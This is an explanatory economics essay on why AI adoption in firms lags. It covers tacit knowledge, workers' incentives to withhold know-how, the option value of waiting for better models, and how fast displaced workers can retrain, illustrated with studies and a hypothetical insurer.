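A firm that rebuilds a process around AI needs to know how the process works now, and much of that knowledge exists only in employees' heads. If AI can use only what the firm has on record, someone has to record the rest first, which lengthens the adoption lag.

### Polanyi's paradox

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use but have not written down and often cannot state. As the philosopher Michael Polanyi put it in the 1960s, "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can recognize a friend's face in a crowd without being able to explain how.

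In 2014 the economist David Autor used the idea to explain why computers had automated some kinds of work but not others, and called it Polanyi's paradox. A conventional program follows rules that a programmer has written, and nobody can write rules for a skill that nobody can describe. Computers therefore took over bookkeeping long before they could do work that depends on judgement or common sense. Autor described two ways around this. Engineers can simplify the surroundings until a machine needs little judgement, or they can use machine learning, in which a program infers the rules from many examples of people doing the task.

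Language models learn from examples, so they may now be able to learn a skill that people cannot describe, provided the firm has examples of it.

Firms face three obstacles in teaching AI what they know. Some knowledge cannot be put into words, such as an experienced adjuster's feeling that a claim is odd. AI can learn this only from many past cases that include what information the adjuster had, what she decided and how the case turned out. Other knowledge is easy to state but unrecorded. A buyer could explain in two minutes why she avoids a certain supplier, but someone has to ask her and keep the answer up to date. Still other knowledge is recorded where AI cannot reach it, such as in separate databases or files that the legal department restricts. Giving AI access takes engineering and permissions, and someone has to decide which record to trust when two conflict.

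In *Labor as Capital*, Cullen, Li and Li (2025) asked 1,039 full-time American workers what they knew that their employers had not recorded. More than 80% reported such expertise in areas such as dealing with clients, managing projects and analysing data, and at least 40% said they had "a lot". About 60% had work-related information in private emails or chats, and a similar share had some in their private AI accounts. People may overrate how much their employer would lose if they left, and 72% of this sample managed someone, so the figures are probably too high for the average worker.

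### A purchase settled by phone

In a hypothetical case, an insurer has to hire dehumidifiers to dry customers' homes after a storm. Staff may order only from approved suppliers and only up to $20,000. The approved supplier cannot deliver for two weeks, so a buyer phones the head of purchasing, who allows a $24,000 order from another firm. She remembers that this firm delivered well after an earlier flood, and she expects mould repairs after two weeks of damp to cost more than the higher price. She adds that the permission is for this storm only. The buyer places the order and enters the code "exception approved".

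An AI agent that later handles purchasing can read the supplier's name, the amount, the date and the code. It can't see the reasons, the time limit or which requests were refused. Suppose the head of purchasing gets 100 such calls a year and agrees to 60, and buyers drop the other 40 requests without entering them. The system then contains 60 exceptions, all approved, and an agent trained on them would learn that exceptions are always approved.

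| Obstacle | What the agent lacks | What the insurer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccessible records | The supplier's earlier deliveries and the cost of mould repairs, which are in the claims system | Connect the two systems and let the agent read both |
| Unrecorded knowledge | The reasons, the time limit and the refusals | Log every request with its reason, conditions and result |
| Knowledge nobody can state | The head of purchasing's sense of whom to trust in a hurry | Collect many of her decisions and their outcomes, or leave the decision to her |

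Connecting two systems might take months. Collecting decisions takes longer, because at 100 a year the insurer needs three years to gather 300 examples. Even then it will not know how the suppliers it refused would have performed.

Changing the process would be quicker. The insurer could let staff order up to $30,000 from any licensed supplier if no approved one can deliver within three days. An agent could apply that rule without the head of purchasing's experience. The insurer would have to accept an occasional bad supplier in return for faster orders.

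Gaps in a firm's records matter more when an agent does a whole chain of tasks. If an order goes through ten steps, and at each step the agent has a 3% chance of needing something unrecorded, only about 74% of orders (0.97 to the tenth power) get through without a person's help. At 1% per step, about 90% do.

### What an assistant learned from support chats

The best evidence that AI can pick up tacit knowledge comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 support agents whose company introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant, trained on past conversations, suggested replies during live chats. Agents with access resolved 15% more issues per hour. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved in both speed and quality, while the best agents became slightly faster but their quality fell slightly.

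*Empowering Business Transformation*, a 2023 literature review, reports that in *Generative AI at Work*, weaker agents with the AI assistant came to write more like strong ones. An early abstract of the study called this suggestive evidence that the AI spread the "potentially tacit knowledge" of more able workers. The caution is justified, since agents who paste in suggested sentences will sound like the people who first wrote them. But the weaker agents also resolved more issues, so what they copied was useful.

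In a later randomized experiment by the online retailer Alibaba, reported in *Generative AI in Action* (2026), support agents with an AI assistant identified customers' problems sooner, finished chats faster and got higher ratings. This confirms that such assistants help, but it is weaker evidence on whether they transfer the best agents' skills.

Chat support is an unusually easy case. The customer's question and the agent's answer are already in writing, the company can measure whether the problem was solved, and similar problems come up thousands of times. A human agent can also correct a suggestion that doesn't fit. The insurer's head of purchasing, by contrast, makes her decisions by phone about twice a week. The small drop in quality among the best chat agents suggests that the assistant had learned good common practice rather than everything those agents knew.

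### Factories with and without digital records

Few workplaces have records as complete as a support centre's. In the Census survey of American factories, McElheran and colleagues found that AI use was linked to predictive analytics (software that makes forecasts) as well as to cloud computing, but not to software that only reports what has already happened. Collecting data was apparently not enough unless a factory was also used to acting on predictions.

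Factories with structured management of production were also more likely to use AI. According to the Census Bureau's *U.S. Manufacturing Management Practices*, the survey scores management from 0 to 1 using 16 questions, with higher scores for practices that are more explicit, formal or frequent. A factory that sets explicit targets and regularly reviews them has probably recorded more of what its staff know. But it may just be better at adopting any new technology, and the survey cannot separate the two explanations.

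Good management does not always leave digital records. McElheran and colleagues describe a study of an American car plant where line workers wrote problems on whiteboards. Managers combined the notes and changed the line, which helped anyone who later worked at the same station. An AI system cannot learn from the notes once someone wipes the board. The plant could replace the whiteboards with tablets, but workers might then report fewer problems, and older factories that adopted AI tended to drop practices that had worked.

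Managers in the survey mostly cited cost or the lack of a suitable use for AI as obstacles, followed by a lack of expertise. Some firms may see no use for AI because they lack the necessary records. For example, a factory that never logged its breakdowns has no obvious use for software that predicts them.

The survey predates the spread of language models, which need less orderly data because they can read free text. Even so, most firms do not yet use AI. Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* puts the share of American businesses using it at 17% to 20% between December 2025 and May 2026.

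### Knowledge outside the firm

A firm can also depend on data that it cannot create alone. *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity* (Zeng, Wang and Sun, 2025) studies listed Chinese firms from 2016 to 2022. It measures how far each technical field had combined with AI by how often the field's patents also carried AI classification codes. Firms with strong AI capabilities became more productive in fields that had combined with AI, but gained little in fields that were unprepared or already obsolete.

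The gains came mainly from progress within fields rather than from firms moving into better-prepared ones. Drug companies' early attempts to use AI, for example, ran into fragmented or inaccessible biomedical data, while later ones could draw on large shared databases. Patents cover little office work such as purchasing, so the result applies best to industries built on science and engineering.

Knowing how to fit AI into a firm's work is itself largely tacit. Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, used 460 million job records to trace AI specialists who moved between some 16,000 American companies. Firms became more productive when they hired from companies that had invested in AI, but only if those companies had few layers of management and experimented a lot. The researchers think staff there learn how AI works in daily operations, which is rarely written down. Experimental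 companies may also attract better people, although the researchers used several methods to rule out such explanations. If they are right, firms cannot get all the knowledge they need by buying software, and the number of experienced people limits how fast that knowledge spreads.

### AI that watches, interviews and documents

An AI system could collect much of the missing knowledge itself. Software can already record an employee's clicks and build a program that repeats them. Cullen and colleagues also cite a surgical robot that learned to stitch from videos of operations, a skill surgeons could hardly put into words. Recording works less well for decisions, because a recording of the buyer's screen would include the exception code but not the phone call. Only 35% of the workers in Cullen and colleagues' survey said their employer made audio recordings, and 26% said it recorded their screens.

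Interviews suit knowledge that people can state if someone asks. Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, had 61 professionals work through simulated cases from their own occupations. Those in sales, for example, negotiated a discount that exceeded their approval limit and could set a precedent for other customers. Two colleagues played by an AI then asked participants what to do and why, and the system turned the answers into a list of facts, procedures and conditions that an AI agent could reuse. Participants could correct the list but made few changes. The session took about an hour per person, including the surveys. The experiment did not test whether an agent with the list would handle the next discount well.

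Results from real companies are scarce. According to *Tacit Knowledge Management with Generative AI* (2026), leading Japanese companies have started pilot projects to pass on workplace know-how with generative AI, but until recently firms used it almost entirely for knowledge that was already explicit.

An AI agent might not need a complete record in advance. New employees don't know the head of purchasing's preferences either, and they find out by asking her. An agent that could phone her, remember the answer and share it with every other copy would need to ask only once. Such an agent would be the drop-in worker that Aschenbrenner predicted, and it would acquire unrecorded knowledge sooner than a documentation project could supply it. This would require people to answer its questions and AI that learns on the job, an ability Patel found models lacked when he tried to coach them.

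### Staff who have reason to keep quiet

An employee who explains her job to an AI may make herself easier to replace. Cullen and her co-authors model this as a wage negotiation. Suppose a worker produces $100,000 a year, the firm gets nothing if her job is empty, and the two split the gain equally, so she earns $50,000. If an AI trained on her records could produce $40,000 without her, employing her would add only $60,000 and her wage would fall to $30,000, which gives her a reason to leave things out of those records. In some versions of the model, so many workers do this that the firm would be better off promising not to train AI on their data.

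To test this, the economists showed half of their 1,039 workers a video explaining that employers can train AI on records of their work. The other half watched a similar video that left this out. The informed group scored 35% higher on an index of stated unwillingness to share. But when the economists asked permission to train AI on participants' answers to the survey, the informed group was only about 3% less willing, a difference of marginal statistical significance. Survey answers are also much less to give away than the knowledge behind one's main job.

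Song and colleagues studied a decision closer to real work. They asked 30 professionals to let AI systems reuse their materials, and 23 (77%) agreed, compared with 30 of 31 who were asked to let human colleagues use them. The groups were small, so the true gap could be much narrower or wider. Those who agreed to AI reuse tended to hold back their conversations more than their written work, partly because the conversations contained sensitive information. Staff would therefore be least willing to release records like the phone call.

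A 77% agreement rate may be enough when many people know the same thing, but it is a bigger problem when each person knows something different. If a process depends on five people who each know an essential part of it, and each independently has a 77% chance of agreeing, all five will agree only about 27% of the time. Managers can pressure those who refuse, but they cannot easily check whether an explanation is complete.

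People also leave some knowledge unwritten on purpose. The head of purchasing may prefer to handle an exception by phone because a written one could attract an auditor's questions or encourage other buyers to ask for the same.

Firms can offer workers something in return for sharing what they know. Participants in Song's experiment said they would be more willing to share their knowledge if they received credit and kept control over it. A large consulting firm is now testing the effect of credit. It has invited around 5,000 employees to train AI agents on their own expertise. *Creating AI Coworkers* (Cullen and Perez-Truglia, 2026) reports that half of the teams are offered recognition, help with promotion and rights that employees keep if they leave. The trial is due to end in July 2027.

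Cullen and her co-authors think paying workers individually for their data would work less well than it sounds. If two adjusters know the same things, the firm needs data from only one, so each has to sell cheaply. They favour letting workers own and sell the data as a group, which would remove the reason to withhold it. Negotiating such agreements would also take time, and their paper is still a preliminary draft.

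### Knowledge that goes out of date

Even a complete record goes out of date. Suppose 3% of an insurer's recorded purchasing rules become wrong each month because suppliers change hands, prices move or managers leave. If the insurer updates the record once a year, about 30% of the rules will be wrong by the next update. An AI agent working from the record would apply those outdated rules, whereas a buyer could phone the head of purchasing and get her current view.

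A firm can keep its records current by having an AI agent pass each exception to a person and store the answer with the reason for it. This takes almost no extra effort and works best where exceptions are frequent. After a rare event such as a major flood, the most recent answer might be several years old, and the supplier named in it might have closed.

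## Whether firms gain by waiting for better AI

An insurer that rebuilds its claims process around today's AI may have to rebuild parts of it for the next model. It could instead keep its old process until the better model arrives and do the work once. The option value of waiting is what a firm gains by postponing an unrecoverable cost until the technology is better, cheaper or better understood. Where this value is large, firms will put off even reorganizations that would already be profitable, which lengthens the adoption lag.

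### When waiting pays

Suppose a reorganization costs $I$ once and then adds $B$ to the firm's profit every year. The firm discounts future money at a rate $r$. If $r$ is 8%, a dollar next year is worth about 8% less than a dollar today. The cost $I$ falls by a proportion $d$ each year, because suppliers get better at the reorganization or AI takes over some of the work.

If the firm waits a year, it loses $B$. In return it keeps its money for another year, which is worth $rI$, and later pays $dI$ less. It should therefore go ahead once

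$$B > (r+d)\,I$$

If reorganizing costs $10 million and the discount rate is 8%, a firm whose cost stays constant should reorganize now for any gain above $0.8 million a year. If the cost falls by 40% a year, the gain has to exceed $4.8 million a year.

An insurer that expects to gain $2 million a year is between these two thresholds. At 8%, that gain is worth $25 million if it lasts forever, so going ahead today would be worth $15 million net of cost. If the cost is falling by 40% a year, though, the insurer does better to wait about 2.2 years, until the cost is down to $4.2 million. That plan is worth about $17.5 million in today's money, so the option value of waiting is $2.5 million.

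Under the rule, only this year's gain counts. So the prospect of better AI is no reason to wait if firms that have already reorganized can switch to the new model cheaply. An insurer that rents its AI gets the better model whether it reorganizes now or later. Waiting is worthwhile only if it makes the reorganization itself cheaper or saves the firm from paying for parts of it twice.

Large firms will usually stop waiting sooner than small ones. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* points out that a firm needs to use an AI system widely enough to recover its large upfront cost. If AI saves an insurer $10 per claim, the insurer needs 80,000 claims a year to reach the $0.8 million threshold and 480,000 to reach the $4.8 million threshold. Small insurers may have cheaper projects, but an insurer with a tenth of the claims can't connect its policy database to a payments system for a tenth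 of the cost.

### Uncertain gains

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck showed in their textbook *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) that a firm can gain by waiting even if costs never fall. Suppose the $10 million project will bring in either $2 million or $0.4 million a year, with equal chances, and the insurer will find out which next year. The average is $1.2 million a year, so going ahead now is worth $5 million. If the insurer waits, it can cancel in the bad case. That leaves a 50% chance of a project worth $15 million next year, which is worth about $6.9 million today.

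For a gain that keeps fluctuating unpredictably, with no trend, and a constant cost, their rule becomes

$$B > \frac{\beta}{\beta-1}\, rI, \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{2}+\sqrt{\frac{1}{4}+\frac{2r}{\sigma^2}}$$

where $\sigma$ measures how much the gain typically changes in a year. At a $\sigma$ of 30%, the threshold roughly doubles, from $0.8 million to $1.7 million. Uncertainty matters less when the cost is already falling quickly. With a fall of 40% a year, the same method raises the threshold only from $4.8 million to about $5.3 million.

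All of this assumes the firm learns something by waiting. An insurer can read about other firms' results, but it may have to try AI on its own injury claims to find out whether it works there. In that case, a small pilot project gives it most of the information for a fraction of the cost of full adoption.

### What a new model makes obsolete

AI developers release major new models often, so a firm that adopts now should expect to upgrade repeatedly. Farzin, Huisman and Kort (1998), in *Optimal Timing of Technology Adoption*, studied firms that know improvements are coming but not when they will come or how large they will be. A simplified version of this problem gives a useful rule. Let $\lambda$ be the average number of major new models a year, and $k$ the share of the reorganization cost that a firm must pay again to use each one. A firm that will adopt the next model anyway should start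 now if

$$B > (r+\lambda k)\,I$$

With one new model a year and a $10 million project, the threshold is $10.8 million if the firm has to redo everything and $0.8 million if it has to redo nothing.

The next table splits a hypothetical $10 million insurance project into parts, with a guess at how much of each the insurer would have to redo.

| Part of the reorganization | Cost | Share to redo | Cost to redo |
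|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, workarounds and agent programs | $2.0 million | 80% | $1.60 million |
| Staff training and new roles | $1.5 million | 30% | $0.45 million |
| Tests of the AI's output | $1.0 million | 30% | $0.30 million |
| Connections to policy, claims and payments systems | $2.5 million | 10% | $0.25 million |
| Written approval rules | $1.0 million | 10% | $0.10 million |
| Clean data and defined fields | $2.0 million | 5% | $0.10 million |
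| Total | $10.0 million | 28% | $2.80 million |

At these figures the threshold is $3.6 million with a new model every year and $2.2 million with one every two years.

Workarounds become obsolete fastest because they make up for weaknesses that developers are trying to remove. For example, Allianz divided the steps of processing food-spoilage claims among seven agents, and a stronger model might do several of those steps at once. The insurer would then no longer need the code that passes work between those agents. Its adjusters would have to learn which mistakes the new model makes. Allianz could still use the same set of past claims for testing, but it would have to rerun the tests.

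Data and written rules remain useful when the insurer changes models because they describe its business. They still go out of date when the business changes, and some data fields may become unnecessary once models read free text well enough.

Experience with an older system can also make a firm reluctant to upgrade. Jovanovic and Nyarko (1996), in *Learning by Doing and the Choice of Technology*, model a firm that gets better at a technology by using it and loses some of that skill when it switches. In a simplified form, a firm that looks only at the coming year switches if

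$$\gamma\,(1-e_{\text{new}}) > 1-e_{\text{old}}$$

where $\gamma$ is how many times as good the new technology is, and each $e$ is the share of output the firm loses through inexperience. Suppose the new technology is 20% better. An expert firm that loses 5% now and would lose 25% after switching stays with the old one, because 1.2 × 0.75 is 0.90, less than 0.95. A beginner that loses 30% now and would lose 35% after switching goes ahead, because 1.2 × 0.65 is 0.78, more than 0.70. A latecomer can therefore overtake an early adopter that stays with its old system too long.

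### What firms lose by waiting

Some work takes just as long however good AI becomes. If an insurer starts recording its purchasing decisions a year later, for example, it will have enough records a year later. An opinion article in Asia Times describes company-wide restructuring as years of work on data pipelines, which move a firm's data to where the firm can use it.

A firm can do the lasting parts early and leave the rest for a better model. In the invented project, the lasting parts are the connections, rules and data, which cost $5.5 million. If they take 18 months, doing them early costs the insurer about $0.7 million in interest. The insurer can then start 18 months sooner when a suitable model arrives. At a gain of $2 million a year, that is worth $3 million. The insurer would lose money on this only if it never adopted AI and had no other use for the data.

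Firms also learn by using AI, as the software developers in the study by He et al. probably did. These skills are another benefit of starting early, as long as they still apply to the next model.

Competitors can raise the cost of waiting. If rival insurers start paying claims within a day, an insurer that takes a week may lose customers. Suppose this would cost it $3 million a year in profit, on top of the $2 million in savings it already gives up by waiting. It would then gain $5 million a year by reorganizing, enough to go ahead even if the cost of reorganizing is falling by 40% a year. If rivals cut their prices instead and the insurer has to match them whether or not it reorganizes, the lost profit is no reason to reorganize sooner.

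Adopting AI after other firms can be cheaper than going first, since a firm can copy a rival's process or hire people who have already done the work. British workplaces that American multinationals bought got more out of their computers without having to work out good management practices themselves.

Firms' expectations of one another can matter as much as the technology. *The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) models a local service economy in which each firm uses AI either to support a full team or to replace part of it. Staff spend some of their wages at local firms, and a full team pays for itself only with enough customers. If firms expect others to cut staff, they expect a smaller market and cut their own staff, which shrinks the market as they predicted. From the same starting point, firms that expect others to rebuild their teams would rebuild their own.

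Firms in this model can reorganize only when an opportunity comes up, which happens at random at an average rate of $\rho$ times a year. A firm that passes up an opportunity to make a change costing $F$ saves

$$\frac{r}{r+\rho}\,F$$

because it postpones the cost until the next opportunity. With one opportunity every two years and a discount rate of 8%, postponing a $10 million change saves about $1.4 million. The model's cost does not fall over time. If it fell by 40% a year, the saving would be about $4.9 million.

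In Banerjee and Wang's model of local services, better AI can start a wave of staff cuts that continues after the AI stops improving. The result is theoretical, and their numbers are only illustrative. They also point out that firms can pay for AI by use, without a large fixed cost. A firm that can do this without reorganizing has little to gain by waiting.

Banerjee and Singh (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, describe another way adoption could spread suddenly. In their model, a firm replaces a person with AI when the AI becomes cheaper than the person, after allowing for the risk of errors. Each additional user spreads the cost of developing the AI more thinly, so its cost per task falls even if it gets no better, which may lead more firms to adopt it. The paper describes how firms should minimize costs under its assumptions and does not forecast what they will do.

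### The "sonic boom" argument

If AI improves faster than firms can reorganize, firms may skip partial automation, in which AI does some tasks in a job and people do the rest. Adoption would then come late but suddenly. Davidson calls this the "sonic boom" argument in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, because people on the ground don't hear a supersonic aircraft until it has passed.

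It is unclear who coined the phrase. Davidson mentions it in passing in his essay, as the name of an existing argument for fast takeoff. He credits the researcher Carl Shulman with many of the core ideas in his own work, though Shulman expects AI to have large economic effects before it matches people at everything.

The tasks in a job are so connected that firms normally have to restructure their processes before a machine can take over some of the tasks. Davidson notes that this restructuring typically takes decades. If AI went from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them in a few years, firms would not have time to restructure.

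The *Takeoff speeds report* illustrates this with an imaginary economy that has 100 basic tasks. Every job needs 90 of them, and a firm can use AI in a job only once AI can do 80 of those 90. If AI masters the tasks in random order, it has to master roughly 89 of the 100 before firms can use it in a typical job, and nearly all of them before it can do the whole job. At ten new tasks a year, almost nine years would pass without visible automation. AI would then go from being unusable to doing entire jobs in little more than a year.

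The waiting rule gives firms a reason to skip partial automation even when they have time for it. Suppose an insurer expects that in five years AI will handle claims without any reorganization. A $10 million project that takes two years to set up would have only three years to earn back its cost, so it would have to bring in about $4.4 million a year, compared with $0.9 million if the insurer expected to use the system indefinitely.

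A long payback time gives firms more reason to wait. Elsie Peng of Goldman Sachs found that computers lowered productivity for four years, then had no clear effect until the eighth year, when statistically significant gains appeared (reported in Fortune, 2026). A firm that expected the same from AI, and also expected AI to do whole jobs within five years, would have no reason to start now. If AI took longer than that, the firm would have missed years of profitable use.

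Davidson himself thinks the argument is only partly right. He expects developers to build AI that can help with part of a job after small changes to the process before they build AI that can do the entire job. Having too little time to restructure would therefore shorten the stage of partial automation but not remove it.

Shulman objects that much of the economy can use imperfect AI. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, a debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, he lists industries where regulation is not a serious obstacle, including software, warehouses and much of manufacturing. He expects AI to make up for weaker general intelligence with advantages such as its enormous experience, and he expects a great deal of economic value to "leak out" before AI matches people. He also expects this to accelerate, because later AI will be better at managing its own introduction.

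Yudkowsky replied that people often fail to use technology that already works. For example, cities could have let driverless cars operate on fenced-off roads, but did not. He expected GDP to grow as usual until shortly before AI ended the world, and perhaps right up to the end. He predicts the same quiet period before a sudden change, but more because societies use technology badly than because restructuring takes a long time.

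So far, the evidence fits Shulman's view better in software, where AI use is already heavy, and Yudkowsky's view better in the rest of the economy, where most firms still use AI lightly.

The argument also depends on the final AI needing little reorganization. If it needs clean data, unwritten knowledge and legal approval, firms that skipped partial automation will have to supply these after it arrives. The delay would then come later but be no shorter.

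Even without such obstacles, firms would not all adopt at once, because their gains differ. Suppose a reorganization costs $10 million now and that cost falls steadily by 40% a year. A firm that would gain $4.8 million a year reorganizes now, while one that would gain $480,000 a year waits almost six years. A sudden wave of adoption requires something that cuts the cost for most firms at about the same time, such as an AI that can do a whole job without special preparation.

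### Are firms waiting?

Surveys from 2025 and 2026 show that some firms are postponing AI projects, but mostly for other reasons than the hope of better models.

BNN Bloomberg's *Business leaders agree AI is the future* (2025) reports a forecast by Forrester, a research firm, that companies would delay about a quarter of their planned 2026 AI spending by a year. The article describes disappointment with results, with only 15% of the 1,576 executives Forrester surveyed saying AI had improved their profit margins over the previous year.

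In July 2026 the consulting firm EY (2026) found that most of the senior American executives it surveyed were reconsidering their approach to AI because of token costs, the fees for the text AI models process. A firm that expects these fees to fall might wait, but lower fees also benefit firms that have already adopted AI. High fees are a reason to wait mainly when they make a project unprofitable now.

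Complexity can also lengthen AI adoption. PYMNTS's *Billion-Dollar Firms Swap AI Hype With Long-Term Capital Discipline, Data Shows* describes a survey of 60 finance chiefs at large American companies, whose expected timelines for fully integrating AI had nearly doubled as they came to see how hard it is to extend AI across a company's systems and controls. They expect the work to take longer, which is different from choosing to start later.

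Most large firms say they are spending more on AI. TechSpot reports that 68% of chief executives surveyed by the advisory firm Teneo in October and November 2025 planned to raise AI spending in 2026, even though fewer than half of their current projects had paid off. The consulting firm PwC found that 74% of business leaders planned to start or increase AI investment within a year, while 81% thought meaningful returns were more than a year away. Dan Priest of PwC told CFO Dive that companies feel they must keep pace with others. PwC sells advice on AI, but his explanation fits the waiting rule, in which rivalry leads firms to invest sooner.

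Firms that are spending more on AI could still be waiting, because they can buy subscriptions while putting off a redesign of their processes, which is much harder to reverse. Most firms use AI only lightly. This may be because they are waiting, because they see little to gain, or because they face obstacles like those that European insurers described to EIOPA.

Firms' spending would be better evidence. A firm that is waiting for a better model should still be cleaning its data and writing down its procedures, because both will be useful with any model, while a firm that expects little from AI has much less reason to do either.

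## How fast workers can retrain and change jobs

When a firm reorganizes around AI, workers have to learn new tasks or find new jobs. For example, an insurer that uses software for routine claims checks needs adjusters who can spot the software's mistakes, and the claims handlers it no longer needs add to output again only once they find other work. If retraining or changing jobs takes years, a shortage of suitable workers can hold back growth even where firms are keen to reorganize.

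### Why the limit applies to partial automation

Suppose an economy needs all its tasks in fixed proportions and AI takes over a share $x$ of the work. If a share $m$ of the displaced workers have moved to the remaining tasks, output is multiplied by

$$1 + \frac{m\,x}{1-x}$$

If AI takes over 20% of the work and all the workers who did it move to the remaining tasks, output rises by 25%. If half of them have moved, it rises by 12.5%. If none have moved, output stays where it was, because the same people are still doing the remaining tasks at the same speed. These figures assume that cheap AI work can't make up for scarce human work at all. Where it partly can, some of the gain arrives before anyone moves.

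Output depends less on people as AI does more of the work. When AI does 50% of the work, raising output by 25% requires one in four displaced workers to change jobs, and at 90% about one in 36. Once AI does everything, output depends on machines, chips and energy instead. The economy could then grow quickly while most displaced workers had no job, so retraining may stop limiting growth long before unemployment stops being a problem.

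### Seven percent of labour a year

If AI takes over a fifth of all work in three years and people keep working the same hours, about 7% of labour has to move to other tasks each year. The difficulty depends on how that fifth is spread across jobs. If AI does a fifth of the work in every job, people can stay in their occupations. Claims handlers, for example, would give up some checks and spend longer on difficult files. If AI does all the work in occupations that employ a fifth of the workforce, about one worker in fifteen has to change occupation each year.

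Estimates of how many Americans change occupation in a normal year differ widely, even within the Current Population Survey, the main official household survey. When interviewers asked people about their present and previous jobs in the same interview, 2% to 5% had switched in 2018, depending on how finely occupations are divided. Comparing the same people's interviews a year apart gives 23% to 45%, largely because staff often classify the same job differently the second time. In *Reconciling Occupational Mobility in the Current Population Survey*, vom Lehn, Ellsworth and Kroff (2020) combined the two measures and estimated that the true rate from 1980 to 2018 was about 70% above the lower one and had been falling. Applying their average correction to 2018 gives very roughly 3.5% to 8.5% a year.

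Moving one worker in fifteen would therefore add between almost one and two times the usual number of moves. Much ordinary switching is also people trading places, which does not shrink any occupation.

Firms could avoid dismissals by not replacing people who leave, but this is slow. Suppose 6% of an occupation's workers move to other occupations each year and another 2.5% retire, as they would if careers lasted forty years. Without new hires, the occupation shrinks by about 23% in three years and takes almost eight years to halve.

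People who want to move can do it much faster. According to Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site, about one in forty users with a résumé on the site starts a new job each month, almost two-thirds of them in a different category of work. That implies about 20% change category each year, but people with a résumé on a job site are more likely than others to be looking for a new job. Older workers switch less than younger ones, according to 2004 figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational mobility and age* (2006).

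Workers under pressure to leave an occupation do not always leave. After correcting for misclassified jobs, vom Lehn and colleagues found that workers in occupations exposed to foreign trade were less likely to switch occupations, and suggested that some get stuck. An earlier study had found that such workers were more likely to switch. When vom Lehn and colleagues put their corrected switching rates into an existing model of a trade shock, the model economy took almost twice as long to adjust.

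### Skills that do not transfer

Workers may adjust slowly to a new technology because they already have skills suited to an older one. *Vintage Human Capital, Growth, and the Diffusion of New Technology* (Chari and Hopenhayn, 1991) presents a model in which each generation, or vintage, of technology needs its own skills. People who have learned the old skills have a reason to keep using them, so a technology reaches its peak use only some time after it appears. Other economists stress that learning takes up working time and that skilled people learn faster. A leap in technology can then lower productivity for a while, and widen pay gaps as firms compete for fast learners.

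Neither explanation accounts for why some transitions are faster than others. In *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions*, Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar (2024) compared how American men changed occupations after two waves of innovation: electricity and assembly lines in manufacturing after 1900, and information technology after 1980. Occupations concentrated in manufacturing grew faster than others within the first two decades. Those that relied on information technology did not grow faster until after 2000, although their relative pay had jumped in the 1980s. Demand for these workers evidently rose long before their employment did.

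The two periods differed mainly in what older men did. After 1900, men aged 30 to 64 moved into the growing occupations almost as readily as younger men. After 1980, they hardly moved, and nearly all of the growth came from younger workers. Adão and colleagues attribute this to how specific the new skills were. Factory jobs in 1900 used much the same mix of manual, routine and mental tasks as other jobs, whereas the jobs that computers favoured used a very different mix. The findings for 1900 are less certain because the economists had to assume that later descriptions of each occupation roughly fitted the earlier period.

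If workers moved quickly after 1900, the long wait for productivity gains from electricity had more to do with buildings, power and management than with a shortage of people willing to work in factories.

When older workers don't change occupations, labour shifts only as they retire and new workers replace them. If 2.5% of the workforce retires each year, shifting a fifth of labour this way takes eight years, even if every new worker enters a growing occupation. Whether the transition to AI would be this slow depends on what work is left for people. A claims handler can probably learn to review difficult claims, which is close to her present job. If the growing jobs are in nursing or electrical work, her experience helps her much less.

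### What retraining programmes achieve

Government retraining in the United States has a mixed record. Brookings notes that many people consider one large federal program, which Congress replaced in 1998, a failure. More recent results are better. In *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues studied 1.9 million periods of federally funded training between 2012 and 2024, comparing trainees with similar people who had only received help looking for a job. Among trainees from occupations highly exposed to AI, such as customer service and office work, training raised earnings by about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 and $3,000 a quarter in 2022–2024.

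Most of that improvement came from people moving into occupations less exposed to AI, and less from courses that taught skills useful alongside AI. In a 2025 version of the study, Lahey, Hyman and colleagues reported that AI-exposed workers who aimed for AI-intensive jobs gained 29% less than those who took more general training. They estimated that 25% to 40% of occupations were "AI retrainable", meaning their workers earned more by moving to more AI-intensive work.

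These results may not hold in a rapid takeoff. The 2025 version attributes the gains to the years when employers were most short of staff and most willing to consider unusual applicants. If AI displaced millions of people at once, many more people would compete for each opening. The study also covers people who chose to train, and it includes about 150,000 training periods a year on average. Redeploying 7% of roughly 160 million American workers each year would mean moving about 11 million people.

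Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too Fast to Adjust*, models retraining as a pipeline with limited capacity. In a simplified version, suppose training places and employers can absorb 3% of the workforce a year and AI displaces 20% in three years. By then 9% have moved to new jobs and 11% are still waiting, and placing them takes almost four more years. If AI displaced the same 20% over seven years, hardly anyone would wait.

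The faster rollout adds little output. If tasks are needed in fixed proportions, output after three years would be 11% higher in the fast case and 9% higher in the slow one, because the speed of retraining limits both. The fast case leaves many more people out of work for years, and in Levy Yeyati's model some become discouraged and leave the labour force permanently. This comparison assumes fixed training capacity, but governments have expanded training enormously in wartime, and having many unemployed people waiting to retrain would give them a reason to do so again.

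### Learning to use AI at work

Most workers will keep their occupation for now and have to learn to do it with AI, but employers do not seem to be helping much. In the Harvard Gazette article *Why AI hasn’t triggered mass layoffs — yet*, Joseph Fuller of Harvard Business School says companies "are not training people formally", so employees use AI as a better search engine and get little from it. Managers may then conclude that the technology is disappointing. Fuller says only about a third of firms' AI experiments succeed, partly because staff do not understand the tools. He bases this on his work with companies, and the article gives no survey figures on training.

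If he is right, more training could shorten the delay fairly cheaply, since using AI for ordinary office work takes far less preparation than entering a new occupation.

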